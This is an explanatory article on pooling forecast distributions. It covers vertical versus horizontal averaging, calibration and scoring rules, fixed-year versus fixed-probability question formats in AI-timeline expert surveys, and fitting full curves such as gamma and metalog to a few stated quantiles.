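# Combining probability distributions over dates and quantities

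## What a forecast distribution is and what combining several means

A forecast distribution assigns probabilities to all the possible values of an uncertain date or quantity, such as the year an event happens, next year's GDP growth, or the number of flu patients in hospital three weeks from now. Combining forecast distributions means turning several of them, from different people or models, into one. This is also called aggregation, opinion pooling or, when the forecasts come from models, ensembling.

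People first combined estimates that were single numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recounts a 1907 report by the statistician Francis Galton on about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger made combination popular among forecasters. According to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), most research since then has still dealt with single-number forecasts, although these carry too little information for making decisions. Work on combining whole distributions has grown more recently in economics, weather and epidemics. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also need to be combined as whole distributions, which is hard because forecasters disagree widely and the outcome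 will come only once.

### Two forecasters and their medians

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about when an event will happen. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that it will happen by the end of 2035, while Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that it will happen by the end of 2055. These two dates leave out how sure each forecaster is, so they aren't enough to determine a combined distribution, and neither is their midpoint, 2045. The table describes Ana's and Ben's beliefs more fully.

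| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 2040 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 2055 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2080 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2100 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

If the probabilities rise in a straight line between the listed years, the average reaches 50% in 2038, much closer to Ana's date than to Ben's. If Ana were instead the less confident forecaster, with only 70% by 2050, and Ben the more confident one, with 30% by 2050, the average would reach 50% in 2050. The combined even-odds year would be twelve years later, even though each forecaster's own even-odds year stayed the same.

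Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, give a starker example of the same loss. On a yes-or-no question, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, an expert who believes yes at 60% and an expert who believes it at 90% both report a median of 1. Ranges lose information too. In 2018 the Duke CFO survey, a poll of finance executives, asked for one GDP growth rate that actual growth had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and another that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Song and colleagues prove that when only 80% ranges like these are available, no rule for producing a single best guess has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the experts and choosing the middle of the possible values. Ranges may do far better in ordinary use, since the proof concerns the worst case and outcomes with known upper and lower limits, but the result is still a good reason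 to ask experts for more than two numbers.

### The basic terms

Each forecaster's column in the table lists points on a *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF. For any year x, the CDF F(x) is the probability that the event has happened by then, so it never falls as x increases. The *density* is the rate at which the CDF rises. Between 2035 and 2040, Ana's CDF rises by 8 percentage points a year and Ben's by 2.

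A *quantile* is the year at which the CDF reaches a given probability. Ana's 90% quantile is 2040 and Ben's is 2100. The 50% quantile is the *median*, the even-odds year in the example. The *tails* are the far ends of a distribution, where a small probability is spread over many years. Ben has a long late tail because he leaves 10% for the event happening after 2100 or never. That 10% is his *beyond-horizon mass*.

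*Variance* measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. A forecast that puts half its probability on 2030 and half on 2040 has a mean of 2035 and a variance of 25. Its *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, is 5 years. We can't calculate Ben's mean or variance from the table, because both depend on which dates his last 10% of probability falls on. If it all falls on 2500 instead of 2110, his mean is 39 years later, but his median is still 2055. If any of it stands for "never", he has no mean date. This is why forecasters usually report dates as medians and other quantiles.

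The last column of the table is also a CDF, and the distribution it describes is a *mixture*. One can draw a date from it by tossing a coin to choose between Ana and Ben, then drawing a date from the chosen person's distribution. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that if every computer model supplies a set of simulated outcomes, pooling all the simulations produces the mixture.

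### Reading up and down, or reading across

The two CDFs can be plotted with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) describes the two main ways of combining such curves as vertical and horizontal.

*Probability averaging* combines the curves vertically, by averaging their heights at each year, and gives the mixture. At 2040 the heights are 90% and 30%, so the combined probability is 60%. *Quantile averaging* combines the curves horizontally, by averaging the years at which they reach each probability. They reach 50% in 2035 and 2055, so the combined curve reaches 50% in 2045.

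Quantile averaging takes the midpoint of the medians at the 50% level, so splitting the difference between them was not a mistake. But the medians alone do not determine the combined forecast at any other level. At 10%, both forecasters say 2030, so either rule gives 2030. At 90%, quantile averaging gives 2070, the midpoint of 2040 and 2100, whereas the averaged probabilities do not reach 90% until 2080. In this example, probability averaging puts the combined median seven years earlier than quantile averaging does, and the 90% date ten years later.

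The shapes can differ as well. Taylor and Meng combine two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie three standard deviations apart. Vertical averaging yields a distribution with two peaks, one near each original. Horizontal averaging yields a single bell curve of the same width, halfway between them, in a region that both forecasters thought fairly unlikely. (When the rule is to take the median across forecasters instead of the average, the direction makes no difference.)

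Whether vertical or horizontal averaging is easier depends on what the forecasters reported. Ana and Ben gave probabilities for the same list of years, so vertical averaging needs only the table. Shandross and colleagues work through the opposite situation, in which each model's forecast consists of values at seven fixed probability levels. Those values can be averaged horizontally as they are. Vertical averaging first requires filling in each model's curve between the reported points, because the values differ from one model to the next.

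### How to tell a good distribution from a bad one

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give probability p happen with frequency p (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024, *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*). For dates, this means that over many questions, about a tenth of the events should come before the forecaster's 10% quantile and about half before the median. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the distribution is, and one can measure it without knowing any outcome. Ana's 10% and 90% quantiles are 10 years apart and Ben's are 70 years apart, so Ana is sharper, but we can't tell from this who is right.

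Forecasters usually aim to make their distributions as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. Calibration alone is too easy a test, because a forecast for tomorrow's temperature that just repeats the historical spread for that date will be calibrated in a stable climate but of little use to anyone deciding whether to pack a coat.

*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) describes the standard calibration check, which is to record the height of each past forecast's CDF at the value that occurred. If the forecasts were calibrated, these heights spread evenly between 0 and 1. Heights bunched in the middle suggest that the distributions were too wide, and heights bunched at both ends suggest that they were too narrow. The check needs a long record. If Ana and Ben's event happens at the end of 2033, the outcome falls at the 34% point of Ana's distribution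 and the 16% point of Ben's, but these two values are not enough to tell who is better calibrated.

Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness into one penalty. The *pinball loss*, or quantile loss, scores a single quantile. If the outcome comes later than the stated p quantile, the loss is p times the gap; if it comes earlier, the loss is (1 − p) times the gap. Suppose Ana's 90% quantile is 2040. If the event happens in 2046, her loss is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If it happens in 2034, her loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. This nine-to-one ratio is chosen so that a forecaster minimizes their expected loss by stating the year by which they think the event has a 90% chance of happening.

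The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution. For a forecast CDF F and an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 0 before the outcome and 1 from the outcome onwards. That step is the CDF of a forecaster who knew the answer, so the score adds up the squared gap between the actual forecast and a perfect one. Lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster puts a quarter of the probability on each of the years 2031, 2032, 2033 and 2034, and the event comes in 2033. From 2031 to 2032 the forecast CDF is 0.25 and the perfect one is 0, a gap of 0.25. From 2032 to 2033 the gap is 0.5. From 2033 to 2034 the forecast CDF is 0.75 and the perfect one is 1, a gap of 0.25. The squared gaps are 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.0625, and each applies for one year, so the CRPS is 0.375 years. For a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is the error in years, as Tyralis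 and Papacharalampous note, so a forecast of 2032 alone would have scored 1 year.

The CRPS and the pinball loss are closely related. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity demand, approximates the CRPS by multiplying the pinball loss at each of the 99 percentiles by the distance between the levels on either side of it (0.02) and adding up the results. A forecaster who has stated only quantiles can therefore be given an approximate CRPS.

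Another common score, the *logarithmic score*, is the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Wu and Griffin describe the CRPS as less sensitive to the tails. Ana puts no probability after 2055, so if the event came in 2056, her logarithmic score would be infinitely bad, while her CRPS would be poor but finite, at roughly 20 years.

### Three uses for the result

The purpose of a combined distribution affects which combination rule is sensible. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, distinguish between forming a consensus, consulting experts and making group decisions. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, make a similar distinction. An outside decision-maker who consults experts may reasonably adjust the judgements of an expert with a poor record, or give that expert less weight. In a group that shares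 responsibility for a decision, it seems fair for every member to have a say, even those whom the others think badly calibrated.

One purpose of combining forecasts is to make the *best prediction*. Any method that improves the expected score is then legitimate, including unequal weights and corrections for overconfidence. When there is no track record, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, propose choosing the rule based on what the disagreement between forecasts represents. If the forecasts describe different possible futures, their disagreement is real uncertainty, and probability averaging keeps it. Quantile averaging cancels the disagreement, which is appropriate when the forecasts are noisy attempts at the same underlying distribution and their disagreement is closer to measurement error.

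Howerton and colleagues tested the idea on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000, with four models. In one set-up, two of the models assumed that immunity fades and two assumed that it lasts. Total cases over a year then tended to be either between 500 and 1,000, when the disease died out after one wave, or between 1,500 and 2,000, when it persisted. Quantile averaging put one of its peaks in the gap between 1,000 and 1,500, and probability averaging had the better CRPS in 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the size of the worst week, the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spread, and quantile averaging did better in 54% of outcomes. That rose to 71% when the true speed was the average of the models' assumptions. The researchers built the true outcomes themselves, so the experiment explains the mechanism well but cannot show which kind of disagreement a real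 panel has.

A combined distribution can also serve as a *summary of opinion* for a reader who wants to know what a field thinks. In that case, correcting the experts' overconfidence would misreport their views. The median is a good candidate for such a summary. Dietrich and List observe that, with an odd number of people, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. It also resists outliers. If five forecasters name 2032, 2035, 2038, 2045 and 2300, the median is 2038, while the average is 2090, which is 45 years from the nearest forecast. Sometimes it is better to show the separate distributions side by side without combining them.

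The remaining purpose is to provide an *input to a decision*. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives a medical example: a model of whether a treatment is worth its cost may need one distribution for patients' survival, because running the model separately for every expert would produce more scenarios than a decision-maker can absorb. The decision often depends on one region of the distribution, such as the outcomes in which a hospital runs out of beds. A planner who has to be ready before Ana and Ben's event might need the chance that it comes by the end of 2035, which is 35% under probability averaging and 26% under quantile averaging. Howerton and colleagues warn that averaging probabilities can prompt needlessly drastic action if the disagreement between forecasts is only noise, and that averaging quantiles can leave people unprepared if the disagreement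 is real. They suggest working out the decision under several rules. If the planner would act at 26% as well as at 35%, the choice between the rules hardly matters.

The analyst first words the question and decides whether to ask forecasters for probabilities at given years or for years at given probabilities. The next steps, in rough order, are to fit a full curve to each forecaster's few answers, choose a scale (years, or perhaps the logarithm of years), decide how to handle the probability of "late or never", and pick a pooling rule. The analyst then checks the rule against past outcomes, if any exist, corrects the spread where the record supports it, and reports the result with the choices behind it.

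## Asking for the forecast: fixed years or fixed probabilities

There are two ways to ask a forecaster for points on their CDF. A *fixed-year question* names a year and asks for the probability that the event happens by then. Ana and Ben answered this kind of question. A *fixed-probability question* names a probability and asks for the year by which the event becomes that likely. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. Ana gives 50% for 2035, so she should also give 2035 as her 50% year. In practice, answers to the two formats can differ by decades.

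### What AI researchers answered in each format

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has used both formats since it began. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part. That round was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

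The survey covers two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Respondents are told to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording, which the 2023 round mostly reused. For HLMI, the fixed-probability version asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% "probability of HLMI existing", and the fixed-year version asks "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL, the fixed-probability version asks for the number of years until a small (10%), even (50%) and high (90%) chance, and the fixed-year version asks for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The mismatch between 40 and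 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier round, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that rounds stayed comparable.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, got one format and the rest got the other, and everyone kept the same format for the whole survey. The two groups therefore differ only by chance, and a large gap between their answers must come from the format. But nobody answered in both formats, so the survey can't show whether individuals contradict themselves.

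Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw 2023 answers, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

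When people were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years. But people who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years. The 10% point was also later in the fixed-year format, at 10 years instead of 5.

The FAOL answers are harder to compare because they mostly describe different parts of the curve. One person could give both a 50% chance within 70 years and a 2% chance within 20 years. The only probability that appears in both formats is 10%, at 40 years in the fixed-probability answers and 50 years in the fixed-year answers. A straight line between the fixed-probability group's 40-year and 70-year answers would give about 23% at 50 years, compared with 10% for the fixed-year group. As with HLMI, the fixed-year answers imply later dates, but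 by a smaller factor.

The effect also appears for the much narrower question of when machines will be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. Respondents who were asked about 2043 gave a median probability of 50%, but about 85% of those asked for their 50% year named 2043 or earlier. For 2073 the median probability was 90%, but more than 85% of the group asked for years gave a 90% year before then.

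Earlier surveys also found this gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports an effect of question format in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 in which fixed-probability questions produced timelines 57% shorter than fixed-year questions did. In a model that also included respondents' demographics, question format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

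The reason for this is less clear. Respondents may take the numbers in a question as a hint about which answers are reasonable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events. Someone with no firm view on HLMI might similarly read "10, 20, 40 years" as the range in which experts expect it, but the ESPAI data can't confirm this.

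### Experiments on the two formats

Studies outside AI have compared the formats on questions with known answers. They disagree about which is better, partly because they measure different things.

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, had people compare bets on an uncertain quantity with bets on a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size sets the chance of winning. One method kept the wheel fixed and varied the value of the quantity, and the other did the reverse. Fixing the value, which corresponds to a fixed-year question, gave answers that were slightly but consistently more accurate, more precise and more often in a logically possible order. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

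Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, found an advantage for the other format, fixed probabilities. They asked 1,147 people questions such as what the dollar would be worth in roubles on a certain day. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they stated the values at their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% levels. Everyone answered two of the question sets in both formats, several surveys apart. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last of these surveys was 0.58 when they stated values and 0.26 when they stated probabilities. Accuracy in the surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in first and last survey accuracy for values, and 17% for probabilities.

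Stating values is therefore the better format for identifying good forecasters, which matters if the analyst wants to weight people by skill. This doesn't mean the values are closer to the truth, because some of the difference comes from the scoring. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, scores for probabilities bunch together when an outcome is unsurprising, which makes good forecasters hard to tell from mediocre ones.

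Accuracy is awkward to compare across formats because each format has its own score. Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, propose judging a combined forecast in any format by the share of individual forecasters using that format who score no better than it does. They reanalysed an experiment in which accounting students saw a year of prices for each of 40 unnamed stocks. The students estimated the chance that each stock would be above $20 three months later, and gave 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for its price, each of which is a pair of fixed-probability answers.

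When the forecasts of 32 students were combined by medians, the combined probabilities equalled or beat those of 87% of individuals. The combined 50%, 70% and 90% intervals equalled or beat those of 82%, 85% and 90% of individuals, respectively. With means instead of medians, the figures were 77% for the probabilities and 68%, 83% and 93% for the intervals, so the probabilities fell behind the 70% intervals. These percentages measure how much a group gains from combining forecasts in each format. They don't establish which format is more accurate, because a group can beat 90% of its members even when all of them forecast poorly.

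Another worry about fixed-probability questions is that people give intervals that are too narrow, and Han and Budescu review the research on this. In a 1999 study by Klayman and colleagues, overconfidence was 5% when people gave probabilities and 45% when they gave 90% intervals. Juslin and colleagues reported a similar pattern that year. But in the stock experiment, Budescu and Du had the same people answer in both formats, and neither format was worse calibrated overall. The students' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide.

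Studies also differ on whether people give wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. In some, 50% intervals were about as wide as 80% intervals. Park and Budescu suggest this is because each participant in those studies gave only one interval and had nothing to compare it with. That is a reason to ask every forecaster for several levels together, as ESPAI does.

Narrow intervals alone can't explain the ESPAI gap. If the fixed-probability answers had the same centre as the fixed-year answers and were just too narrow, their 10% year would be later, but for HLMI it is earlier. The experiments also didn't involve events decades away, so they give little reason to trust one ESPAI format over the other.

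### How the format limits the choice of rule

When respondents give probabilities for the same years, as Ana and Ben did, an analyst can average them without fitting curves. The mean fixed-year answers for HLMI were 18% at 10 years, 35% at 20 and 55% at 40. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% at about 35 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and got 34 years for the same group, so the fitting made little difference here.

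Averaging years is harder with these answers. For FAOL, the median probability at 50 years was only 10%, so most of the fixed-year group did not reach 50% within the years they were asked about. Estimating their 50% years would require extrapolating their curves beyond the answers they gave.

With fixed-probability answers, the analyst can instead combine the years directly, but the mean is a poor choice when some answers are extreme. The mean answer to the 50% question was 1,310 years for HLMI and about 784,000 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" as 100 million years, so fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce the FAOL mean. The median avoids this problem. Median pooling gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability, so each median in the table above is already a point on the median-pooled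 curve for its half of the sample.

To combine the two formats, an analyst needs a full curve for every respondent, because half the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Adamczewski points out two more cases that require curves. The fixed-year answers for HLMI and FAOL share only the 10-year and 20-year points, so combining them at any later date requires curves. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys at one calendar year also needs them, because "in 10 years" meant 2032 in the first survey and 2033 in the second. Naming calendar years in the question would avoid the second problem.

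A question about a single fixed year leaves most of the curve unknown. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles when the subject is a quantity, such as the share of US work hours in 2030 that generative AI will assist (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For one event, AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, it asked for the probability by 2040, and the median expert gave 60%. That answer is compatible with a probability of either 5% or 40% by the end of 2026.

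### What to do when the formats disagree

Using only one format makes sense if there is evidence that it is more accurate for the kind of question being asked. The 2017 ESPAI paper found no clear guidance on this in the forecasting literature, and Grace and colleagues still did not know in 2024 which format was more accurate.

ESPAI pools both formats, assigning them to respondents at random and weighting them equally. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probability half reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, the fixed-year half after 34, and the pooled curve after 24, in 2047. Equal weighting treats the two formats as equally trustworthy, and the pooled estimate is good only if their errors roughly cancel. If both formats push people's answers too late, the average will be too late as well.

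The analyst needs to choose the weight given to each format deliberately. Suppose the fixed-year group gives an average probability of 35% by some date and the fixed-probability group gives 55%. Weighting the two formats equally gives 45%. If three times as many people answered in the fixed-probability format, weighting each person equally would give 50%. If people weren't randomly assigned to formats, the groups might also differ in who was in them, and the analyst couldn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the format.

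Averaging probabilities also turns the gap between formats into extra spread. By the reasoning of Howerton and colleagues, this is hard to defend, because the gap is a fault in the measurement and not evidence about when HLMI will arrive. One could instead combine the answers to each format separately, then average the two resulting years at each probability.

*Reporting both* requires no judgement about weights and lets readers see how much the answer depends on the question format. Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading, that expert opinion on these dates is unstable or undefined, in which case there is no single belief for a pooled curve to recover. He still favours publishing a pooled result alongside the separate ones, because readers will remember one headline figure, and if they have to choose it themselves, they may choose the one that suits them. He also notes that ESPAI is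 inconsistent, because it reports HLMI and FAOL separately, although they are two wordings of nearly the same question, but pools the year and probability formats.

Pooling with equal weights and printing the two halves next to the result seems the best default for a forecast that will inform a decision. This takes one extra line in a table.

### Checking the answers

A forecaster's probabilities can't fall for later years, and their years can't get earlier for higher probabilities. In the 2023 ESPAI, 196 participants broke this rule at least once, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Some people may have misread the fixed-year question as a request to divide 100% among three dates. An answer of 20%, 30% and 50% would then follow the rule but mean something different. The researchers therefore also removed answers that added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling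 probabilities elsewhere. This affected seven people.

People seem to get confused more often when they state values than when they state probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and more signs of misunderstanding when people state values, and Zhu and colleagues give examples of people whose five values ran in reverse order, or rose and then fell. Sorting a reversed set would make it coherent, but the analyst would be guessing at what the person meant. It is better to flag the problem while the forecaster can still fix it.

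Respondents can also confuse the units. Some ESPAI respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. That is almost certainly right for 2033, but it would turn an answer meant as 2,500 years into 477.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% pass all these checks and are very common. The median answer for the chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, and more than a quarter of the fixed-year group gave 100% for retail salespeople by 2073. Taken literally, these answers express certainty, but many of the respondents may just have been rounding.

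Whether this matters depends on the pooling rule. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 0%, and the analyst replaces the 0% with a small number. If that number is 1%, the average is 5.5%; if it is 0.1%, the average is 5.05%. Rules that multiply forecasts together are far more sensitive to the choice. One of them takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasters is the square root of the product of their odds. It gives a probability of 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. If the analyst leaves the zero in place, the combined probability is zero whatever the other forecaster said, unless the other said 100%, in which case it is undefined. An analyst who plans to use such a rule should let forecasters choose "less than 1%" or "more than 99%" and then ask those who do for a number, because any replacement made afterwards is the analyst's own opinion.

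## Turning a few stated points into a full distribution

Once the answers have passed these checks, the analyst has a few points on each forecaster's curve and often needs the rest of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a typical set of points, from a LEAP round that ran in April and May 2026. Panelists forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming this happens before 2100. AGI here means roughly a commercial AI system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts as a group gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

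These quartiles are 13, 24 and 39 years from 2026. Suppose a single forecaster had given all three. From the answers, we can tell only that the year by which this forecaster thinks AGI is 95% likely falls between 2065 and 2100. An analyst who needs a specific year has to assume a shape for the curve.

### Why three points do not fix a curve

Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagines an expert who states the three quartiles of a normal distribution. Infinitely many other symmetric, single-peaked distributions have the same quartiles, including the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. If the quartiles are 2040, 2050 and 2060, the 95th percentile is 2074 for the normal distribution and 2113 for the Cauchy, and the 99th percentile is 2084 for the normal and 2368 for the Cauchy.

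Asking for more points helps, but less than one might expect, because people can't state their beliefs exactly. Gosling adds the expert's 10% and 90% points, then allows each stated probability to be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Almost any symmetric, single-peaked curve still fits the stated points.

The number of points can also affect the width of the resulting distribution. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), curves based on only two of an expert's values had wider intervals than curves based on three of the expert's quantiles.

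### When no fitting is needed

When everyone answers the same question in the same format, Adamczewski thinks it may be better to combine the raw answers, because this adds no assumptions to what people said.

Straight lines between the stated points are often enough. TU Delft's *How to construct experts’ distributions* calls this kind of construction minimally informative, because it adds nothing to the stated quantiles. In its example, one expert gives 10, 40 and 65 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The analyst spreads 45% of the probability evenly between 10 and 40, and another 45% evenly between 40 and 65. The remaining 10% lies below 10 or above 65, and the analyst still has to decide how far it extends.

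### Choosing the limits and the family

The first step in fitting is to choose the *support*, which is the range of values the curve allows. A waiting time can't be negative, and a share of work hours must lie between 0% and 100%. The normal curve with quartiles of 2040, 2050 and 2060 breaks the first of these limits, since it puts about 5% of its probability before 2026. The AGI question also has an upper limit of 74 years, because it supposes that AGI arrives before 2100. (A forecaster's probability of "never" has to be handled separately.)

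The next step is to choose a *family*, a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that set the curve's shape. The gamma, Weibull and lognormal families start at zero and have a long right tail, which suits waiting times. The beta family suits quantities with limits at both ends. When the range of possible values is fixed, each of these families has two parameters, so it can match two stated points but usually not a third.

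The shifted log-logistic family, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses for three quantiles, has a third parameter. Its value at probability p is

Q(p) = μ + (σ/γ) × [(p/(1 − p))^γ − 1].

The median, μ, is 24 years. The upper quartile is 15 years above it and the lower quartile 11 years below. The ratio 15/11 equals 3^γ, because the odds at the upper quartile are 3 to 1. That gives γ = 0.28 and σ = 11.6, which put the 95th percentile at 77.5 years. Adamczewski knew of no three-parameter family that could match any three points, but this family can, as long as both the values and the probabilities increase. Its weakness is that the analyst can't choose where the distribution starts. In this example it starts 17 years before 2026 and puts 4% of its probability in the past.

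*Quantile-parameterized* families avoid the search for best-fitting parameters by building the curve from the stated points. They write the value at each probability as a weighted sum of fixed functions. In the metalog family, which Keelin introduced in 2016, the formula is linear in the weights, as Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, explains, so three points give three simple equations. For a waiting time x with a lower limit of zero, the three-term version is

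ln x = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − 0.5)L, where L = ln(p/(1 − p)).

At the median L is zero, so a₁ = ln 24 = 3.178. At the quartiles L is −1.099 and 1.099, and solving those two equations gives a₂ = 0.500 and a₃ = −0.232. Setting p to 0.95 then gives ln x = 4.342, so x is 76.9 years.

Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025) survey the many alternatives to the metalog in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. In *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, Hadlock and Bickel present J-QPD, a family that passes exactly through a median and any symmetric pair of quantiles, such as 10% and 90%, within limits that the analyst sets. Adamczewski used smooth interpolation, which joins any number of points with a simple curve. The method is proprietary, but the curves he fitted to the ESPAI answers are public.

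The table shows what several of these choices do to the AGI quartiles. All figures are years from 2026.

| Curve | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull through the outer quartiles | 13.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 66.8 |
| Gamma, shape 1.8 and scale 16 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Lognormal through the outer quartiles | 13.0 | 22.5 | 39.0 | 86.0 |
| Shifted log-logistic | 13.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 77.5 |
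| Metalog with a lower limit of 0 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 76.9 |
| Metalog with limits of 0 and 74 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 61.1 |

The choice of curve hardly matters between the quartiles. All six curves give a 41% to 44% chance of AGI within 20 years, and a straight line gives 41%. But the 95% point ranges from 2087 to 2112. Only the last curve satisfies the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, while the others put between 3% and 7% of their probability after that.

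The lognormal curve appears to fit worst, giving 53% at the year for which the forecaster said 50%. We should expect the forecaster's answer to be imprecise by about three percentage points, so the quartiles are weak grounds for rejecting the curve. It is better to ask the forecaster for a 90% or 95% year.

### Choosing a loss function

When a curve can't match every point, the analyst needs a *loss function*, which measures the total misfit. The computer then searches for the parameters that minimize this misfit.

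Until Adamczewski's reanalysis, every analysis of ESPAI fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers by minimizing the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. He found that the typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two points exactly and completely missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

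Squared error allows this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points the same way everywhere on the curve. Adamczewski recommends *log loss*. If p is a stated probability and q is the fitted one, the loss is

−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

added up over the stated points. Moving from 90% to 99.98% and moving from 50% to 59.98% both add about 0.01 to the squared error. The first adds 0.53 to the log loss and the second adds 0.02, so log loss treats the first miss as 26 times worse. When Adamczewski refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared. The curves still couldn't pass through all three points, and most were close to the ones that squared error had produced.

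One can also measure the misfit in years instead of probabilities. If a forecaster answers 5, 20 and 150 years, a five-year miss counts the same at each point, although it could double the first date and would barely change the last. Minimising squared error in years therefore tends to favour matching the late dates.

*Standard error estimation in meta-analysis of studies reporting medians* (2022) describes a method of this kind for medical studies that report quartiles but no mean. The method fits normal, lognormal, gamma, beta and Weibull distributions by minimizing squared error in the reported values, then keeps the family with the smallest error. For the AGI quartiles, it would select the Weibull, which misses the median by about 0.03 years. A metalog with a lower limit of zero fits the quartiles exactly, but its 95% point is ten years later than the Weibull's, so a close fit at the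 quartiles is not evidence about the tail.

### Whether to insist on an exact match

Adamczewski argues that a fitted curve should at least pass through the points people gave, and that overriding their answers would need a theoretical reason. For example, believing that the quantity is the sum of many small independent parts would justify a normal curve. He found no such reason for using a gamma curve. But Gosling points out that people's answers are imprecise, so matching them exactly may not be worth much.

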